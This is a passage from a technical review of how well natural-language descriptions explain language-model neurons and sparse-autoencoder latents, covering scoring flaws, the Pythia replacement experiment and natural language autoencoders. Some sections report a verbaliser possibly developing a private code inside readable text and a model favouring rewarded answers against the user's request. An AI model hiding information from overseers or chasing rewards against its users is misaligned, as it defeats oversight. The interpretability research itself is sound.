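The scores can also differ widely on real latents. Paulo and colleagues report one that activates on parts of web addresses, whose description scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily distinguish a marked address from other marked text, but a simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the latent. Of the tests they compared, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of the descriptions, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

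### Neurons in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 work reports that the vast majority of the descriptions for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored poorly in simulation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average score of 0.160 on a sample of 400 neurons, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variance. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of what activates the neuron strongly. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its descriptions, but human descriptions were still better.

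In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 neurons sampled from this top group, which makes up about 0.6% of all neurons. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. The neuron was active in 64% of cases (precision). They also collected text on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the description. The text fit in 50% of cases (recall, also called sensitivity). The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

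The original scores missed such errors because they came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. However, the audit counts any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed only to describe strong activations, so some of the misses may be weak activations that matter little.

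Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents years, and the model is completing "The year after 2023 is", giving the neuron the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran these tests on groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times or places, choosing the neurons whose descriptions scored highest. On most tasks, changing these neurons changed the answer no more often than changing randomly chosen ones. The exception was numbers, where neurons chosen by their descriptions did better than chance but far worse than neurons chosen by their measured activations.

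No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, so a weak effect could have been due to the neuron rather than its description. In the first layer, however, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, so the relevant neurons existed but the descriptions didn't identify them.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". With a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items", it's unclear whether to expect activity on "pasta". Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language than in English.

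### The gain from sparse latents

Paulo and colleagues compared latents and neurons directly. They scored each unit on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The active passages were spread evenly from weak to strong activations. To be fairer to neurons, they counted only the most active neurons on each token. The table gives median accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
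|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 latents | 76% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 16,000 latents | 73% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons per token | 62% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000 latents | 81% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons per token | 55% | 53% |
| Random descriptions | 51% | 51% |

Latents are clearly easier to describe than neurons, but the typical description of a Gemma latent scores only about halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. The simulation scores were also low, at about 0.3. They can't be compared with the 0.160 for GPT-2 XL because the passages were selected differently.

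Using a more capable model to write the descriptions raised accuracy only up to a point. Median fuzzing accuracy was 70% with descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B, 76% with the 70B version and 75% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human descriptions of 100 latents also scored 75%, although they scored higher than Claude's in simulation (0.36 against 0.30). The shortfall therefore probably comes largely from the latents or from the limits of a short description, and using an even more capable model to write the descriptions may not remove it.

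More recently, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe their own latents, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter latents and their reference descriptions. The filter rejects latents that mix unrelated meanings, and it also rejects descriptions as vague as "things" or "important words". An average score over the latents that pass such a filter would overstate how well sentences describe the whole dictionary.

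Better simulators have raised scores somewhat. Chen gave GPT-4's 2023 descriptions of the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model released in 2026 that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. The average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197. Jev scored 0.331 on 49 latents from GPT-2 small, which corresponds to about 11% of the variance. The passages in that test were chosen to avoid the flaws discussed below.

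### Balanced tests of rare events

In a typical test, the latent is active in half the passages, but most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text. If a description has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a scorer using it is right 90% of the time on a balanced test. But if the latent is active in only one passage in a thousand, then in 100,000 ordinary passages the scorer would correctly mark 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly mark 9,990 inactive ones, so 99% of its positive answers would be wrong. If the model used activations predicted from descriptions in place of the real ones, each of these false positives would turn on a latent that should be off.

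Detecting this problem requires larger tests. A scorer with a 3% false-positive rate would still classify all 100 of 100 inactive passages correctly about one time in twenty. On ordinary text, its false positives would outnumber the active passages 30 to 1. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive passages per latent, which is enough to compare averages over 1,000 latents but gives almost no information about any single latent's false-positive rate.

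The choice of metric doesn't solve this. SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, reports accuracy, the share of right answers, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* reports F1 instead, because accuracy is misleading when a latent is nearly always inactive. But F1 also depends on the mix of passages. In the example above, it would be 0.90 on a balanced test and 0.02 at the natural frequency.

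Random inactive passages can also make the test too easy. If a latent is active on "Friday" only in delivery dates, few random passages will contain the word, so the test can't distinguish the description "Friday" from "Friday in delivery dates". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes up to 50 passages in which the latent is inactive but a similar one is active. It also tests the 100 latents whose ablation does the most damage alongside 100 random ones, which could show whether descriptions are worse for the more important latents.

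### Latents from untrained transformers

A description can fit a latent well even if the latent reflects nothing the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and score the descriptions.

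In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance. But in the smallest models, random weights lowered the scores, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

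The likely explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors, and an autoencoder can give that word its own latent. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent's strongest examples were all on the word "trainers", and another's were all on "papers". Such latents are easy to describe but require no learned computation. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, which would fit with latents becoming more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and didn't show the same increase.

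Paulo and colleagues had also included a random control, but they randomized the autoencoder and kept the trained language model. The control's median fuzzing accuracy was 55%. This shows that training the autoencoder matters, but it does not show that the resulting latents depend on anything the language model has learned.

Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Some latents in the trained models, but none in the random ones, were active on many different tokens and still had good descriptions. An average description score doesn't show this difference. Loss recovered does separate the two, because a random transformer predicts so badly that there is no performance to recover.

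### Scoring well without the description

A simulator may also get the right answers from something other than the description. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026) studied this in a related setting, where language models used explanations to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. Simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four simulators and lowered the score of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

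Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops the simulator from solving the task itself, but an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for then beat every real method. Poché and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that simulators ignore explanations. The results also don't transfer directly to latents, because a simulator with no description can't guess whether a latent responds to weekdays or web addresses.

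For latents, the test passages themselves can give away the answer. Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of latents. Most active passages had the strongest activation exactly in the middle, so a rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked needs neither the text nor the description. This rule was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had scored the descriptions. (Both figures give active and inactive passages equal weight.)

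Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks in inactive passages were placed at random instead, the middle-token rule would score 88.0%, which is not reliably better than the language models. A rule that uses only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 96.9%. These results don't show that the language models used these cues, and on the 16 passages per scorer where the middle-token rule was wrong, the models rarely made the same mistake.

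Simulation scores have a related weakness, because a simulator can do fairly well by recognising which passages are active without locating the active tokens. Chen separates the two contributions:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B\hat{B}}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

$r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gave every token its passage's true average would score $\sqrt{B}$. This score is 0.35 for the toy unit and averages 0.288 for the GPT-2 XL neurons, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Even predicting activity throughout the first five passages in OpenAI's files would score 0.227, because those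 passages are the most active for 398 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the passages in that order.

Chen's remedy is to cut passages at random positions and repeat the test with descriptions shuffled between latents. Shuffling lowered Jev's score on the 49 latents from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so the descriptions contain information about their latents and the simulators use it. Most of Jev's unshuffled score (0.285) came from locating tokens within passages. Jev's ranking of the latents was similar on the original and the cleaned-up passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so the flaws may distort the level of the scores more than the order of the latents. All 49 latents come from one autoencoder on GPT-2 small.

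### Testing what a latent causes

All three scores concern the text that activates a unit. Paulo and colleagues also tested descriptions of a latent's effect on the model's output. They increased the latent's activation while the model continued a prompt, and measured how much more likely a second language model found the description $z$ after reading the altered continuation than after an unaltered one:

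$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{unaltered text})\big]$$

A strong enough change to almost any latent would make its effect obvious, so the test compares latents at the same average change in the model's predictions. Latents from trained autoencoders scored higher than random ones, especially in later layers. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones, which suggests that some latents seem hard to explain only because researchers are describing what activates them instead of how they affect the model's output.

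*From Input to Output* (2026) scores two descriptions of each latent, one of the text that activates it and one of the tokens it promotes. The second score includes a penalty for wrongly naming tokens the latent suppresses. A language model then judges whether the two descriptions fit together. This could expose a description that fits the activating text but misrepresents the latent's effect on the output.

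A description of a latent's effect on the output can't replace a description of what activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Someone who knew the latent's effect could predict what would happen if it were active, but would still have to work out from the text when and how strongly it activates.

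## Running a model on its written descriptions

A model running on written descriptions of its latents would need a value for every latent at once, and each wrong value would add an unwanted vector to the result. Scores for single latents therefore don't show how well such a model would predict text. Paulo and Belrose built one for a single layer, and their experiment is the most direct measurement so far of how much computation written descriptions preserve.

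### Replacing the encoder with Llama

They trained a transcoder to approximate the feedforward block in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens from Pythia's training data. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token. An automated pipeline then wrote a one-sentence description of each latent.

Normally, the transcoder's encoder computes the latents from the block's input. Paulo and Belrose replaced the encoder with Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta, which saw only the descriptions and the text:

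1. Show Llama a passage with the last token marked, together with the description of one latent. Ask how strongly the token fits the description, as a whole number from 0 to 9.
2. Record the probability that Llama gives to each of the ten numbers and calculate the expected rating. If Llama gives 0 a probability of 70% and 5 a probability of 30%, the prediction is 1.5.
3. Convert the prediction to the latent's usual range of activations.
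4. Do the same for all 32,768 latents, keep the 32 largest values and set the others to zero.
5. Turn these values into a vector with the transcoder's decoder, put it into Pythia in place of the block's output, and measure the loss on the next token.

Testing 10,000 prompts in this way took about 327 million predictions.

Step 3 is necessary because Llama's raw ratings are badly calibrated. They imply high activations far too often, by several orders of magnitude. The remedy is quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a latent's predictions but changes their values. Let $F_{\text{pred}}(a)$ be the share of Llama's predictions for a latent that are no higher than $a$, and let $F_{\text{true}}(a)$ be the same share for the latent's true activations. The corrected prediction is

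$$\tilde{a} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(\hat{a})\big)$$

For example, a prediction that is higher than 99.95% of Llama's predictions for a latent is replaced with the activation that is higher than 99.95% of the latent's true activations. If the latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of Llama's predictions for it stay above zero. Paulo and Belrose estimated the true distribution from 10 million tokens, because running a transcoder takes little compute. Llama's predictions take more, so they were limited to 10,000 for each latent.

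### No better than deleting the block

The transcoder damages the model even before any words are involved. Paulo and Belrose compared each modified model with checkpoints from Pythia's training:

| Source of the block's output | Share of Pythia's training data that gives a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Original block | 100% |
| Transcoder with its true latent activations | about 25% |
| Transcoder with all latents predicted from descriptions | 10–15% |
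| Nothing (output set to zero) | about the same as with descriptions |
| Descriptions without quantile normalisation | barely trained |

The percentages are rough, because Pythia's loss on these prompts did not fall steadily during training.

All the checkpoints have the same number of parameters, so a share of the training data is also a share of the training compute. The right-hand column therefore gives compute-equivalent fractions. Pythia does about as well with the block deleted, so nearly all of the 10–15% comes from the rest of the network. Its similarity to the 10% for GPT-4's sparse autoencoder is therefore not evidence that the descriptions work well. Better descriptions could have raised the 10–15% to about 25%, the level of the transcoder.

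Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the latents' activations with predictions and kept the true activations for the rest. When they replaced the latents whose descriptions had the highest detection scores, the loss was only slightly lower than when they set part of the transcoder to zero, whatever fraction they replaced. When they chose the latents at random, the predictions did more damage than zeroing. So for a typical latent, assuming it was inactive would have been better than using its description. Without normalisation, they could not preserve the model's performance even when they replaced only 20% of the latents.

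A repeat of the experiment used a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer. With its true latents, the autoencoder reduced Pythia's performance to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data. Predicting the latents from descriptions again gave a loss close to the loss from zeroing, in this case zeroing the whole residual stream. This is probably a worse failure than the transcoder's, since zeroing the whole residual stream normally does much more damage than zeroing one block. However, this test used only 1,000 prompts, and the calibration works much less well with so few.

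### The specificity a large dictionary needs

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to false positives. On each token, 32 latents should be active and 32,736 should not. A simulator with 99% specificity wrongly activates 1% of the inactive latents, or about 327. The figures in the table are for a simulator that also finds all 32 active ones.

| Specificity | False activations per token | Share of predicted activations that are real |
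|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

The specificity they observed was around 80%. To have no more false activations than true ones, the simulator would need about 99.9%.

Keeping only the 32 largest predictions limits the number of active latents but doesn't ensure they are the right ones. If the false activations were as strong as the true ones, a simulator with 99% specificity would get about 3 of the 32 right. With 80% specificity, it would get about one right every six tokens. Llama's ratings contain some information about strength, so the real results should be somewhat better.

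The requirement becomes stricter as dictionaries grow. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which 235 are active per token, so the same standard would require a specificity of about 99.9992%.

Quantile normalisation raises specificity by setting most predictions to zero, but it also removes correct positive predictions. An average latent in the Pythia transcoder is active on one token in 1,024, or about 10 of 10,000. Suppose Llama gives a positive rating to 9 of those 10 tokens and to 2,000 tokens on which the latent is inactive. Normalisation keeps only the 10 highest ratings. If the top 50 ratings belong to 5 active and 45 inactive tokens in random order, about one of the 10 tokens kept will be active. Normalisation then raises specificity from 80% to 99.9% but lowers sensitivity from 90% to 10%. If every latent behaved like this, about 32 would be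 predicted active on each token, matching the true number, but only about 3 of those predictions would be correct.

The result depends on how the predictions are calibrated. In a variant of the experiment, Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the distribution of true activations on the test prompts instead of the 10-million-token sample, and the rewritten model did better than the model with the block deleted. But this calibration gives the simulator information that the descriptions don't contain. For example, if a latent is never active on the test prompts, all its target values are zero, so normalisation sets the latent to zero whatever Llama predicts.

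They expect the ordinary calibration would approach this result with 100,000 prompts, because 10,000 contain too few examples of rare activations. That would require about 3.3 billion predictions, and they don't claim to know the outcome. The descriptions may therefore be slightly better than deletion, with some of their value lost because the calibration sample was too small.

### The same result as 0% and as 97%

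Since the descriptions and the deletion gave similar losses, the loss recovered relative to deletion is about 0%. Relative to a uniform guess over the vocabulary, the same result would be close to 100%. Pythia's original loss on the prompts was 3.19 nats, which is 7.6 nats below the 10.8 for a uniform guess over about 50,000 tokens. According to the 2022 scaling law, a model of Pythia's size trained on 10–15% of its roughly 300 billion training tokens would have a loss about 0.2 nats higher. A rise of 0.2 nats out of 7.6 would give a score of 97%, and if the true rise were twice as large, the score would still be 95%.

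The 0.2 nats is an estimate because the loss increases that Paulo and Belrose plot can't be used directly in the formula for loss recovered. They took the absolute difference between the modified and original loss for each prompt, then reported the median because a few prompts had extreme values. But an absolute difference counts an improved prediction as a loss increase, and a median doesn't reflect how large the extreme values are. If a replacement added 0.1 nats on 90% of prompts and 5 nats on the other 10%, the median would be 0.1 and the average 0.59. Descriptions and deletion could therefore have the same median but different average losses.

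Several features of the design favour the descriptions. Llama predicted the latents only for the last token of each prompt, so the descriptions never determined the block's output at earlier tokens, which the attention heads in later layers could still use. The decoder's trained weights, rather than words, determined what each latent did to the output. The transcoder's skip connection also has no description. If it remained in the rewritten model, as the method implies, it supplied part of the output, and the descriptions contributed less than the comparison with deletion suggests. (The residual-stream autoencoder has no skip connection, and its result was similar.)

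Other parts of the experiment's design also put the descriptions at a disadvantage. The simulator, Llama 3 8B, was small even for 2024, and a newer simulator clearly beat a Llama model of the same size in the tests on GPT-2 small described earlier. The pipeline also wrote each description without comparing the latent to similar ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest adding such comparisons so that each description has to mention what distinguishes its latent. A better simulator with better descriptions would probably recover more than nothing, but their experiment does not show how much more. It also tested only one block of one small model.

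### A new description for every activation

In the Pythia experiment, one sentence per latent had to be right for every possible text. Natural language autoencoders avoid this, because one network (the verbaliser) writes a new text for each activation vector and another (the reconstructor) rebuilds the vector from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two networks in two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and writes down the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The reconstructions then explain 30 to 40% of the variance.
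2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector, and training makes it more likely to write those that lead to the closest reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style. This stage raises the variance explained to the 60–80% reported for the Claude models.

These scores are much higher than the Pythia result would suggest, but they measure distance between vectors instead of next-token loss. The verbaliser also receives the activation it describes as input, while Llama predicted the activations from the text alone.

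In a variant of the rabbit-and-mouse experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a model on a vector that came from English, replacing the original activation with the reconstruction of the edited text instead of steering the model. Claude Opus 4.6 never changed its rhyme, but Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently wrote "mouse" when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located its planning of the rhyme. Replacement can therefore work at a well-chosen layer and token, but the experiment did not test it on ordinary text.

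The descriptions also leave out information that is easy to find in the vector. In *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev independently developed a similar method and compared its descriptions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. At the final token of a passage, a probe identified the language with 99.5% accuracy. A language model that read the descriptions scored 50.7%, about chance. It scored 78.5% when the training text included several languages. A probe always identified the first digit of the answer in two-digit arithmetic problems, but the descriptions contained that digit only 52% of the time and never gave the whole answer correctly.

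### Readable text with false claims

A verbaliser and a reconstructor could develop a private code, since training rewards any text from which the vector can be rebuilt. In some early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text become garbled while reconstruction improved. In their later systems, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The information therefore seems to lie mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in their order or exact choice, although the quality of the writing declined during training. The descriptions also contain some padding. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that, in experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small penalty on length made the descriptions about 40% shorter and lowered the variance explained by only 0.015.

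However, readable descriptions can be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Claude Opus 4.6 system's claims about the input text were accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. In a more severe test on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers told Claude to write false summaries for the warm start, then trained the autoencoder as usual and compared it with a normal one.

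| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two systems reconstructed the activations almost equally well, although 99.3% of the claims from the second were false. In the normal system, training improved reconstruction while making the descriptions less accurate. (A language model judged whether each claim was true of the text.)

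A few true words may account for much of this. Claude usually quoted the last token of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else, and a system trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that token, reached 67%. False claims can also be informative if they are false in a consistent way. For example, if the description names the wrong Microsoft product, the reconstructor can still use that name as evidence that the vector relates to Microsoft.

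A small unreviewed experiment supports this second explanation. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions were not supported by the text. The variance explained was about 0.41. Swapping these details for others of the same type, such as one city for another, lowered it by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the details lowered it by only 0.072. The details, though mostly false, therefore carried more of the information than the topics and style.

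This could be consistent with the seemingly conflicting finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They deleted individual claims, and they describe the pattern as noisy. Each of a description's few true claims could matter more than each false one, while the many false claims together still contribute a large part of the reconstruction's accuracy. The reconstructor uses the words in both kinds of claim as clues to the vector, so a false claim can still help.

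Training can make the claims more accurate without making reconstruction worse. The same unreviewed experiment added a reward for names and numbers that occur in the input. After 800 more training steps, the share of names and numbers in the descriptions that occurred in the input rose from 12% to 42%, and the variance explained stayed at about 0.42. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims during a short final phase on Qwen3-8B, and accuracy also improved substantially. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Both rewards check claims about the input text, because nobody has a list of true claims about the model's processing to check against.

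### Information about the model's state

Some tests do show that the descriptions contain information from the activation itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations to form analogies. A familiar example is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give something close to "queen". The verbaliser mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. These vectors don't come from any passage, so the verbaliser could not have succeeded just by guessing the original text.

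Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period when a book was written. For nearly every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it was given descriptions of its own activations than when it was given the text itself. The descriptions made explicit information that the model represented but could not report when asked.

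More accurate reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more informative. All of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved during the first 100 training iterations. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written and mentioned plausible methods for solving mathematics problems less often. They suggest that this information may contribute too little to reconstruction for training to preserve it.

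The researchers also tested whether a description could show why the model had made a mistake. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark suggested that a wrong option was correct. To find out whether the mark had caused an error, the researchers removed it and checked whether the answer changed. A language model then tried to work this out from a description of Qwen's activation at the mark. Its performance did not improve after the first 100 iterations or with any of their changes to the method, possibly because a single activation contains little information about what Qwen would have done in a different situation.

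Changing a description can provide causal evidence, but it doesn't establish what the words refer to. In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a system prompt showed Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description and steered the model along the resulting difference vector, which made odd answers more common. They interpret this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector could equally represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards certain answers, since steering would have the same effect in each case.

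### From describing a state to describing a computation

An autoencoder describes what the model represents at one point. To describe what happens between two points, Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a natural language transcoder. It takes the difference between the residual stream before and after a stack of layers, turns this difference into English, and then reconstructs it from the English alone:

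$$\Delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{text} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{\Delta}$$

In the first experiment, the stack consisted of all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. Adding $\hat{\Delta}$ to the residual stream before the first layer gives the model a new final state, and therefore a next-token prediction that depends on the English description. Hao compared these predictions with the original ones on 5,000 examples:

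| Measure | After the warm start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 12% | 50% |
| KL divergence between the predictions (nats) | 5.57 | 2.22 |
| Same most likely token as the original | 11.9% | 29.5% |

A divergence of 2.22 nats is large. If it is measured from the original predictions to the new ones, it equals the loss that the substitution would add on text sampled from the original model. That is about ten times the estimated increase from the descriptions in the Pythia experiment, although here the descriptions replace the work of the whole network instead of one block. Even with 50% of the variance explained, the model chose a different token more than two thirds of the time.

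Hao also checked whether 100 of the descriptions gave a plausible account of what should come next, and whether they correctly identified which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. Of these, 48 passed the first check, 48 passed the second, and 20 passed both. About 23 would be expected to pass both if the results were unrelated. In this sample, then, plausible descriptions were no more likely than implausible ones to be right about the layers' effect.

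Even accurate descriptions of this kind could leave the computation unexplained. The difference across all 24 layers, together with the input token, determines the prediction, so a text that only listed the most likely next tokens might reconstruct much of that difference. The warm start makes such texts more likely, because the model that wrote the training descriptions was given the most likely next tokens and the largest changes in their scores. Hao chose the whole network because its behaviour seemed easier to describe than the work of a few layers. A stack of two or three middle layers would be a better test, since a list of likely next tokens would reveal less about what those layers had done.

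## Why so little is recovered from language models

The descriptions in the Pythia experiment failed mainly because false positives outnumbered correct activations. Sparse dictionaries also leave a reconstruction error, which grows when several layers use them at once. Neither fact explains why the descriptions were so imprecise or why dictionaries leave so much out. There are at least four possible explanations: language models may contain too many small mechanisms to describe, researchers may be describing the wrong units, swapping in an explanation may itself cause damage, or the descriptions may be too short. All four could be true, but they lead to different predictions about which networks should be easier to explain.

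### A long tail of small mechanisms

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. They call these skills quanta. A model has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill helps on a share of tokens

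$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$, a model with the $n$ most common skills has a loss of about

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This has the same shape as observed scaling curves. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, $\alpha$ is also the exponent that relates loss to model size. Michaud and colleagues measured this exponent as 0.083 on six Pythia models.

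The table uses the same formula to give the share of the possible reduction in loss that an explanation would recover if it perfectly covered the most common skills and no others. The right-hand column uses the exponent of 0.34 from the 2022 scaling law, which is higher because that law treats 1.69 nats of the loss as irreducible.

| Skills explained | Exponent 0.083 | Exponent 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
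| 1,000 | 46% | 92% |
| 1 million | 70% | 99.2% |
| 1 billion | 83% | 99.9% |

Halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills with the lower exponent and about 8 times as many with the higher one. So the length of the tail depends heavily on how much of the loss is irreducible, which also made the compute-equivalent fractions uncertain.

Even with the shorter tail, an explanation can score well while leaving out most of a model's skills. Suppose a model has learned a million skills and someone explains the most common thousand. With the exponent of 0.34, the explanation recovers 93% of what the model gained by learning all million. Yet a model with a thousandth of the parameters could have learned those thousand skills.

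The evidence for this account is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial problems whose frequencies followed a power law. The average loss fell smoothly even though the loss on each problem dropped suddenly. This shows that separate skills can produce a smooth scaling curve, but it doesn't show that they do so in language.

For language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they calculated the gradient, which gives the direction in which training would adjust the parameters to predict that token better. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that such tokens depend on the same parts of the model. Many groups were coherent, including one in which the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. On a logarithmic plot, the group sizes fell with a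 slope of −1.24, compared with −1.08 in theory. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with quite different exponents.

Michaud and colleagues found that larger Pythia models predicted more tokens with a loss near zero, as Nanda had recalled in the dialogue with Greenblatt and Shlegeris. But most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats, and the loss on a typical token improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This weakens Nanda's suggestion that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lies in a few crucial places, although the Pythia models are much smaller. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens may depend on many skills, or that there may be no discrete skills at all. They say the assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest.

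Later theoretical work also gives the quantization model mixed support. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the scaling exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) nevertheless bases a new scaling law on it, in which a language model's size and its supply of unique text jointly limit how many skills it can learn. Whether skills are discrete matters little for interpretability, because an explanation of the common skills would omit the rare ones even if the language model learned them gradually.

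A long tail of rare mechanisms can't explain the Pythia result by itself. If it were the only problem, describing the common mechanisms would recover much of the loss. Paulo and Belrose described every latent in the dictionary and recovered about none of the loss caused by deleting the block. The tail is a better explanation for the GPT-4 autoencoder, which kept 98.2% of the performance by one measure and the equivalent of 10% of the training compute by another.

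### Latents as the wrong units

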